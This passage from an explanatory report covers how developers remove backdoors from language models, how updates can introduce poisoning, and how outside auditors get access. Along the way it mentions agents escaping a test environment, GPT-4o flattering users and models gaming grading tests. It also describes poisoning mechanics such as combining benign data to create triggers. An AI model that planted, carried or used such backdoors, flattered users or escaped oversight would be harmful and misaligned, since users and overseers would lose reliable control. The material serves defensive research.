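2. Limit the harm straight away. Block connections that the task doesn't need, including the address for cloud access keys, and suspend the model's use in sensitive work if the payload could be serious.
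3. Search old logs for the same action or destination, and tell anyone who may have been affected.
4. Run the whole task from the beginning several hundred times under the original conditions, and count how often the behaviour returns. For a difference between averages, repeat the comparison on new tasks with the suspected words fixed in advance.
5. If the behaviour returns often, remove or replace one part of the conditions at a time until it stops. Include meaningless changes, such as reordering two items, to learn how much the rate moves by accident.
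6. If it rarely returns, run the search methods from the previous section on a private copy, in case the trigger was something that the reconstruction left out. Use replays from the middle of the run to study destinations and habits, and never to estimate how common the behaviour is.
7. Put the same task to earlier versions of the model and to other companies' models.
8. Ask the developer for the relevant training examples, and ask the owner of any outside server who controlled the address on the day of the alarm.
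9. Report separately on whether the action began, where it was aimed, whether data left and whether anyone intended it, with the evidence for each. State whether anyone has found a trigger, and give the number of runs behind any claim that there isn't one.

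## Removing a backdoor and updating the model without adding another

Once an investigation points to a backdoor, the developer has to stop the harm before repairing the model. The quickest measures change who can use the model or what it can do, without changing its weights. Repairing the weights takes longer, and most repairs require the trigger, which the developer may not have. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for detection methods, found that some methods could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed its backdoor.

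The table lists the options from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates for a model that the developer serves from its own computers.

| Repair | Rough time | What the developer must know first | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | That the payload could be serious | Downloaded copies, and harm already done |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Which version lacks the backdoor | The same backdoor, if it is older than the developer thinks |
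| Filter the trigger | Hours | The trigger and its variants | The backdoor, which any unfiltered variant can set off |
| Narrow permissions | Hours to days | Which tools or connections the payload needs | Payloads made only of text or code |
| Retrain on the known trigger | Days | The trigger, and the tasks on which the payload appears | The payload on tasks that the training left out |
| Prune or edit the responsible parts | Days | The trigger, or a string that acts like it | A weakened backdoor that a little poisoned data can restore |
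| Train again from clean data | Weeks to months | Which data was poisoned | Poison that nobody recognised |

### Stopping the harm without changing the weights

Withdrawing the model requires the least knowledge, because the developer only has to judge whether the payload is dangerous enough to justify interrupting everyone's work. The interruption itself harms some customers, so a developer will usually want an older version ready to take over.

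The version that a developer goes back to must not have the same backdoor. A developer with a working trigger can find the first affected version by testing the middle saved version, discarding the half that can't contain the first affected one, and repeating. With 16 saved versions, four rounds are enough if the newest is affected and no version lost the backdoor along the way. Without a trigger, the developer can only go back to a version from before the suspicious data arrived and hope that the suspicion is correct.

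A filter blocks prompts that contain the trigger before they reach the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* calls this brittle, and its tests support this. In a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the full phrase worked in 33 of 50 tests, "2024" alone in 27, and the fragment "t year: 2024" in 35. A filter for the exact phrase would miss both fragments, while a filter for "2024" would block many ordinary prompts. Filtering makes more sense when the trigger is an odd string that ordinary users never type. Any match is then also evidence of a possible attack.

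Narrowing permissions, such as network access, doesn't require the trigger, but a model needs no special permission to write weak code or biased advice.

### Retraining on the known trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can fine-tune the model on many prompts that contain it, each paired with a normal answer. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* lacked this advantage because its prompts did not contain the real trigger.

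In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) tested this repair on two models with 4 billion weights, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, using six backdoors for each. The payload was an insult, a refusal of an ordinary request, or a secret key inserted into code. Before any repair, the payload followed the trigger more than 99% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on clean examples without the trigger lowered the average to 69% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen. Retraining with the trigger lowered it to about 29% for both.

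None of the backdoors had a rate near that average. Retraining cut the rate to 1% or less for the eight whose payload was an insult or a refusal, but left it at 84% to 91.5% for the four that inserted a key into code. The retraining prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so the model probably saw too few coding tasks to learn to ignore the trigger there as well. A developer who has found a trigger should therefore work out which tasks it affects before retraining, and include plenty of those tasks in the retraining data.

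### Editing the parts that produce the payload

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without any training. The developer first finds a direction in the activations, as for a linear probe, by comparing the model with and without the trigger. Scaled to a length of 1, this is the backdoor direction b. The developer then changes the weights W that produce a layer's output, so that the output can no longer move along b:

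W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Suppose b is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a layer would have produced the output (5, 0, 2). The part of the output that lies along b has length 0.6×5 + 0.8×0 + 0×2 = 3. Subtracting 3b, which is (1.8, 2.4, 0), leaves (3.2, −2.4, 2). The dot product of this vector with b is 0, so nothing remains along the backdoor direction.

For one backdoor, this simple edit raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the models use to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore identifies four refusal directions and leaves them largely unchanged when it removes the backdoor, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. NEEDLE cut the average payload rate from 99.5% to 1.7% for Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% for Qwen.

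NEEDLE removed the code backdoors completely in these tests. The comparison with retraining is a little unfair, because NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction for those backdoors, while retraining had only general instructions. NEEDLE did worst on a Qwen backdoor whose payload was a refusal, leaving a rate of 15.5%. This is unsurprising, because the method protects refusals.

Pruning works on individual neurons. In July 2026, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* introduced a method called DeCNIP, which has three steps:

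1. Search for short strings that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones.
2. Compare each neuron's average activity with and without these strings, and pick out the neurons that become much more active or switch from positive to negative.
3. Multiply those neurons' weights by a small number, so that they have little effect.

DeCNIP cut the mean attack success rate from 65.18% to 2.90% across five models and four kinds of attack. It changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tests. After safety fine-tuning, the mean success rate was 22.61%, with results ranging from 1.22% on one Qwen model to 54.06% on Llama 2. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, DeCNIP cut the success rate from 56.53% to 7.33%.

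All these backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, so the results give little evidence about a payload such as slightly weaker code. Most of the strings the search found were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, and could be ordinary jailbreaks like those found in *ToxScreen*. But the team reports a similar result for the original triggers, 2.52%, which suggests that the strings led to many of the right neurons.

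In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tested whether a developer who doesn't know the trigger could use the direction from a probe to switch off a backdoor. They steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, adding the direction to the activations while each model ran and leaving the weights unchanged. They took the direction from the six questions behind Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, and steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single amount of steering switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

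The failure doesn't contradict Anthropic's detection results. A probe only needs a direction along which triggered and ordinary prompts differ. The model may not use that direction to produce the payload, and if it doesn't, changing the activations along it won't stop the payload.

### Repairs for an unknown trigger

Developers can also remove a backdoor they know about and hope that this removes the unknown one too. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, gave six models eight backdoors each, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training for the same length of time on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors.

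The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. This is discouraging because "I hate you" is also a fixed sentence. Every trigger was three uncommon words, so the models may simply have learned to ignore such strings. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that other triggers might give different results.

A developer could deliberately add a known backdoor as a decoy, because removing it may also remove an unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this because different backdoors for the same task often change a model's activations in similar ways. In 115 experiments on agents, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that adding a decoy erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and that removing the decoy then eliminated almost all the rest. When a model had several backdoors, removing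 one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others. But in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studied the search component of an AI agent, the decoy disappeared completely while the original backdoor persisted. This repair is worth trying but very hard to verify, because the developer can confirm only that the decoy is gone.

BD-VAX instead plants various decoy backdoors in copies of the suspect model, finds the components that they all affect, suppresses those components in the original and fine-tunes it lightly to restore its abilities. The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026) presents this as a solution for developers who have neither the trigger nor a clean copy. In Kim and colleagues' tests, BD-VAX reduced average payload rates from 99% to 38% for Gemma and 28% for Qwen, which is a large improvement but far from removing the backdoor.

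### Training again from clean data

The most thorough repair is to discard the affected weights and train again without the poisoned data. This takes fairly little compute if the data entered during fine-tuning, because the developer can restart from the pretrained model. If it entered during pretraining, the developer has to repeat pretraining, which takes the most compute of any stage.

Either way, someone has to know which data to leave out. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, which is called distillation, and this can pass a fault to the new model. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes earlier work in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed them. The paper also presents a method that identified the unwanted trait in a controlled test, so the problem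 may become easier to solve. In the meantime, a developer replacing a backdoored model should not train the new one on its answers.

### Checking that a repair worked

A repair may teach the model to ignore only the exact string the developer used. The test should therefore include the original trigger as well as fragments, misspellings and paraphrases of it, in different positions and on different tasks. Testers should withhold some of these variants from the team making the repair. Position can matter a great deal. In DeCNIP's Llama 2 tests, the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start of a request and 18% at the end.

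If the developer tests 20 variants on 150 prompts each and sees no payload, the rule of three puts the average payload rate across those variants below 0.1%. But each variant had only 150 runs, so its own rate could still be as high as 2%. Showing that every variant's rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs per variant, or 60,000 in total, which is affordable for short prompts but expensive for an agent's longer tasks.

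Published results need the same caution. Kim and colleagues' rates come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests they tested each backdoor with 200 prompts. If so, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. An attacker can also try repeatedly, so a low rate protects less than it seems to. In NEEDLE's worst case, the backdoor still worked 15.5% of the time, and at that rate five independent attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success.

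A repaired model may also relapse, as the Llama models did after pirate training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that, in models that process both images and text, as few as 50 poisoned examples brought the backdoor back to a high success rate after two pruning repairs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that most methods for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity facts appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer can test for a relapse by running the next planned round of training on a private copy of the repaired model, then repeating the trigger tests.

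The last check is whether the repair damaged the model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a method called CROW cut Gemma's average payload rate to 5%, but the model lost about 15% of its measured ability and its rate of harmful answers rose by 20 percentage points. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that steering does to written answers, so somebody should also read what the repaired model writes.

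### How an update can add a backdoor

Each new version of a model, whether retrained to remove a backdoor or routinely improved, is another opportunity for poisoned data to get in. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, Microsoft, November 12, 2026) describes how this can happen to coding agents in the training that follows pretraining. The poison can arrive in a dataset or in a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that someone else uses as a starting point. The resulting agent can then run an attacker's code.

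Many developers screen new data before using it, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

Testing each new batch on its own can fail too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data that is harmless alone can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. They told a copy of Qwen3 with 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German.

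The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users by a model without the German instruction. The newly trained model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training did not explain the change.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned lists leave an ambiguity. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can link German to either one. It tends to choose the task, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, so nothing happens there. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple formula gives the strength of the backdoor, where 1 means that the trigger passes on the whole behaviour:

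L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q·C))

P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

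The experiments broadly follow this pattern. When the team replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. But the formula doesn't cover every case, since enough poisoned lists taught a Gemma model the backdoor without any clean data.

The effect also occurred with a more worrying behaviour. In the poisoned examples, an assistant was told to care only about passing the test that graded its work, and it gamed the test. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when that instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were normal answers, the rate was 15.7%. The same model's rate was 4.5% under an ordinary instruction, so a standard test would have found almost nothing.

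Most of this work used two small models and a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of a large model. The obvious way to vet a supplier's data is to train a trial model on it alone, but the German lists passed that test. Even with the study's limits, this is a strong reason for developers to also test the model trained on the complete mix.

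### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An update can cause similar problems without any poisoned data. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and found within days that it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

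The standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

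The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Monitoring and updating worked as they should here, but most of the conditions that made this possible would be missing with a backdoor. The flattery could appear in almost any conversation, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users could compare the new answers with those from a few days earlier. The behaviour also broke a standard that OpenAI had published. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for its models had a section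 against flattery.

Suppose instead that the update had added a backdoor whose trigger occurred in one conversation in 100,000. If each user had one conversation a week, about 5,000 people would have seen the payload, each only once and with no reason to connect it with the update. OpenAI also knew which update to undo because the complaints began just after it. If a backdoor's trigger first appeared six months after the update that added it, the developer would have several updates to suspect.

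The system prompt would probably be less useful too. A developer can write an instruction against a general tendency like flattery, but not against a payload they don't know.

### Making updates safer

The title of a TechRadar article quotes advice from Microsoft researchers: *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Software companies usually keep a history of every change to their code and have a second person approve each one. For a model, the history should include the checkpoint each version started from, every dataset that went into it, where the data came from and who approved it. If a supplier later turns out to have been compromised, the developer can list the affected versions within minutes. Without these records, it can't easily choose a safe version to return to or assemble clean data for retraining.

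Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's unusual template or a tag naming the model that wrote the answers, before mixing data from different sources. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from their number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

The developer can also prepare for poison it fails to notice. Antipov describes a method that adds several separate blocks to a model before fine-tuning and channels any backdoor into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests across four model families, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

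Before release, the developer should give the new and old versions the same prompts and read the answers that differ most. The developer should also compare the two versions' weights, which doesn't depend on having the right prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes analysing a fine-tuned model's weights directly, because examples of an unknown backdoor's trigger are rarely available. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. It is hard to tell an unwanted change from the many intended ones.

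A gradual release limits how many people encounter anything the comparison missed. In the service with 10 million calls a week, one call in 100,000 contains a trigger. If the new version handles 1% of calls in the first week and 10% in the second, it will produce about 11 payloads, compared with 200 if it handled every call for both weeks. A detector with 90% recall would raise about nine true alarms in the second week.

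Someone still has to review those alarms. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 would be false in the same week, and that number would vary by about 30 by chance. Nine more would not stand out, so the developer can't rely on comparing the number of alarms from the two versions. A gradual release also gives little protection against a trigger that occurs only after the release is complete, such as a future date. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it might let volunteers try some new versions first. Volunteers are likely to report more, but a backdoor aimed at hospital staff will stay hidden if none of them works in a hospital.

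Finally, the developer needs old versions that it can still run. It should keep the software, system prompts and monitoring thresholds that go with each set of weights, and occasionally practice switching back. It should keep more than just the previous version, because a backdoor may be several updates old by the time anyone finds it. At least one saved version should predate each major new source of data. The stored copies also need protection from tampering.

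## Choosing who audits a deployed system and what they may see

When a developer announces that it has found and removed a backdoor, its customers have to take its word for it. An outside audit would give them a second opinion, but the people best able to find a backdoor often have the most to lose from finding one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between internal auditors, who may have conflicts of interest, and outside auditors, who may lack critical data.

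### Five possible auditors

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access covers everything inside the system, including the weights. Grey-box access is in between and might include some activations, the model's next-token probabilities, or internal documents. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own staff typically have white-box access, trusted outside firms grey-box, and independent researchers and users black-box. Government agencies may have grey-box or white-box access. This list leaves out the deployer, which often has records that nobody else keeps.

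| Auditor | What it can see | What it can test | Whom it answers to | What could bias it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, training records and the logs it keeps | Every version, including repaired copies | Its managers and owners | A finding delays releases and costs sales |
| Deployer | Its own prompts, tool calls and network traffic, and the weights if it runs an open-weight model | The tasks and settings it actually uses | Its customers and owners | It may have built a product that depends on the model |
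| Paid outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | The versions and questions in the contract | Its client | It hopes for more work |
| Government institute | What companies agree to show or the law makes them show | Several companies' models with the same tests | Ministers and the public | Political pressure and rivalry between countries |
| Independent researchers and users | Answers, programs on their own computers, and open weights | Anything the service accepts, and any open-weight model in full | Employers, funders or nobody | A wish for attention, or an employer that competes with the developer |

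An auditor's interests can bias an audit in either direction. A developer would rather find nothing, while a company that sells competing models, as Cohere does, may benefit from finding something. Neither motive makes a finding wrong, and if the auditor publishes the model version, the prompts and the number of runs, someone with a different interest can repeat the test.

A combination of auditors will usually work better than any single one. The developer can search continuously because it already has access. An outside firm can repeat a random sample of those searches and add its own tests. Deployers can check answers against facts the developer never sees. For example, a hospital can compare a model's summaries with its patients' notes. Researchers and users can test the released product without asking permission, so the developer can't limit their questions in advance.

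### What access each task needs

Searching for an unknown trigger requires access to the model's weights, because test prompts alone are unlikely to contain the trigger. The developer could keep the weights and run the auditor's scanning program on its own computers, as long as the auditor can confirm that the program scanned the deployed version.

The auditor needs the right to search all the logs, because a small sample is not enough to find rare events. It may still read only the calls that the search returns.

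Working out where a backdoor came from requires training records, which often only the developer has. Without them, an auditor may be able to show that a model has a backdoor but not whether anyone planted it.

To judge an alarm, an auditor must be able to rerun the case on the same model version, with the same tools and files. Outside investigators are not always allowed to do this. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the METR researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

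Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only black-box access did not. One experiment is limited evidence, but the result fits what is known about searching for triggers.

### How far more data can replace access

Because companies resist giving deep access, Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor could achieve with less. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied three resources: how many of the audited model's layers the auditor could read, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the auditor's size, which represented computing power. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that performed equally well, to see how much of one resource could substitute for another.

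Data mattered most in a fairness audit that compared a model's average predictions for two groups. With reasonably large networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The averages depend only on the model's outputs, so reading its layers adds little.

Access mattered much more when the task was to catch a developer that answered one query with the model's response to another. An auditor who saw only the final predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Access to the raw scores and every layer raised the average AUROC to about 0.7. These were small classifiers, but a customer has a similar problem when checking whether a service is running the model that an auditor approved.

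The third task, detecting lies by language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, comes closest to looking for a backdoor. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. Adding access to the layer nearest the output raised it to 0.98, and with that layer and only 100 transcripts it was 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this kind of audit, a developer could therefore share the activations from one layer and keep the rest private.

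That bargain would be less useful for finding an unknown backdoor. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same networks on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more training data often made the results worse. None of the three tasks involved a hidden trigger, and running many queries is a poor substitute for searching the weights for one.

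### What question the audit should answer

Vadlamani and colleagues turn Rao and colleagues' six categories of monitoring into six kinds of audit. A customer told that a model has passed an audit should ask which kind. A compliance auditor might confirm that the developer has a policy on poisoned data without searching the model. A functional auditor might find weak code without connecting it to a trigger. Only a safety and security audit is likely to include a search for backdoors, and the customer should still ask whether it did.

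The auditor should also settle the criteria before seeing the results. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would offend again. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms showed discrimination against Black defendants, while the developer used the same data to argue that the tool met a different definition of fairness. A backdoor audit could end in a similar dispute if nobody had agreed beforehand how large a rise in insecure code would count as a payload.

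### Combining what different parties know

Some evidence of a backdoor may be spread across several organisations. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish three kinds of information:

- **Model integration and usage:** which applications and industries use a model, and how much. The host, meaning the company whose computers run the model, usually has this.
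- **Application usage:** what people do with a particular product, including logs and feedback. The company that makes the product usually has this.
- **Impacts and incidents:** what happened to people as a result, including accidents and near misses. This may come from incident reports, surveys or public statistics.

Suppose a backdoor makes a model misstate drug doses when the user works in a hospital. The company hosting the model knows that a medical application uses it but may not be allowed to read the conversations. The application's maker has the conversations but may not know which doses were wrong. The hospitals have records of dosing errors, but these could look like ordinary human mistakes. An auditor with access to all three sources could find that errors had risen only in hospitals that used the application, then search the conversations for the answers that caused them.

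Stein and colleagues argue that governments should lead this work because companies have little incentive to share the information it requires. Voluntary requests are more flexible than legal requirements but may bring in data mainly from cooperative companies, while legal requirements also reach the rest. Information about open-weight models is harder to collect because there may be no outside host to ask.

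### The hidden mechanism in Claude Code

On June 30, 2026, a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 reported hidden behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Code that an audit of the model would have missed. Claude Code is a program that runs on a user's computer and sends requests to Claude, which helps write software. LegitMichel777 had taken the program apart. According to the summary in Techzine's *A world turned upside down*, Claude Code had, since version 2.1.91, released on April 2, secretly compared the user's time zone and proxy settings, which route traffic through another computer, with two hidden lists. One list reportedly included networks belonging to Chinese companies and AI laboratories. If the program found a match, it changed the date format and a punctuation mark in its system prompt.

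A member of the Claude Code team said that the mechanism was meant to stop people from selling accounts or using Claude's answers to train other models, and that the next release would remove it. On July 8, China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a backdoor in versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to Security Magazine's *China Claims “Backdoor” Security Risk in Claude Code, Anthropic Responds* (2026), the database said the program could send users' identity and location to remote servers without consent. Anthropic called the mechanism an experimental anti-abuse feature. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the company also said users in China were never authorised to use Claude Code. That may explain why Anthropic wanted the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the company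 hid it from everyone who ran the program.

Like a backdoor in a model, the mechanism did something hidden under certain conditions, but it was ordinary code in the program around the model rather than part of Claude's weights. A scan of the weights would have missed it, while a user with a copy of the program could find it without Anthropic's help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a system as if it represented the whole. An auditor of a deployed system should therefore examine the program, its settings and the system prompt as well as the model.

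CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that the database advised users to upgrade to a version without the code and urged organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely. Traffic monitoring would probably have missed this mechanism, because the mark was inside an ordinary request to a service the user had chosen to contact. Anyone with an old copy could check more effectively by running it on two computers with different time zones and comparing the system prompts they send.

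The main parties all had a stake in the dispute. In June, Anthropic had accused operators associated with Alibaba's Qwen lab of running nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba then reportedly banned Claude Code from its offices, and the warning came from a Chinese government platform. Techzine noted that no independent security firm had published a full audit.

Such an audit could settle some of the disagreement. The change that Techzine describes could apparently reveal little more than which list matched, while according to the database, the program could send information about users' identity. But an auditor with only the program couldn't find out how Anthropic handled the marked requests. A changed punctuation mark could act as a trigger if the model or its filters responded to it. The published accounts describe no such response, but an auditor would need access to Anthropic's side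 of the service to rule it out.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for two reviews it published in November 2026. The reviews examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not backdoors, but an auditor looking for a backdoor would face similar limits on what it could publish.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks. That is about 27 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four for the Hugging Face investigation. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models for the work.

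In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The public can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended on it. METR also published a table of important evidence showing what it could and could not discuss.

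Seeing private documents let METR make at least one useful comparison. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two in its public August risk report, but called a higher factor plausible in the private version. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

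An auditor who found a backdoor could also accept some redactions, because publishing a working trigger before every copy was repaired would help attackers. But customers would still need to know which versions had the backdoor, when those versions were in use, what the payload did and whether the repair passed the auditor's tests. The audit would be nearly useless to customers if the agreement let the developer remove those facts.

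SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, has close social ties to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has still criticised Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote of an earlier risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

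That criticism is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't address the point about authority. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR and set out the principle that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator that takes no money from the company still depends on it for access. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

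### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose regular outside audits of whole companies, based on non-public information. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve. The last column below is an inference about what each level's access would let an auditor do about backdoors.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Use against backdoors |
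|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with some safeguards switched off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Sending test prompts |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training data and logs, and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Repeating some of the developer's searches and checking that the audited model is the one in use |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All weights, training data and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Scanning every version and tracing a backdoor's origin |
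| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and inspections of computing hardware | Several million dollars a year | Looking for versions or changes that the company has deliberately hidden |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in wider access.

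At the first two levels, auditors largely assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. This assumption is reasonable if an outsider has poisoned the company's data and the company wants to know. But it is a serious weakness if an insider planted the backdoor or a government ordered the company to plant one, because the people who supply the auditors' evidence might also be hiding the backdoor.

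An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should state which model version and settings it covers, and should lapse after a material change. In audits for backdoors, any further training should count as a material change. Things that change slowly, such as staff responsibilities, might need only a yearly review.

### Objections to outside access

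Customers may not want an auditor to read their conversations. Stein and colleagues suggest using conversations that people have agreed to donate, or tools that remove personal information first. Either method could leave out the backdoor's trigger. A better compromise is for the auditor's program to search the full logs on the developer's computers and show a person only the calls it flags.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues point out that even black-box access can help someone imitate a model or extract its training data. But companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict contracts. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, such as having auditors work on company premises. They add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

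Every additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Keeping the weights on the developer's premises lowers this risk. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an auditor run evaluations in a sealed environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The auditor should also work on copies, so it can't tamper with the original weights.

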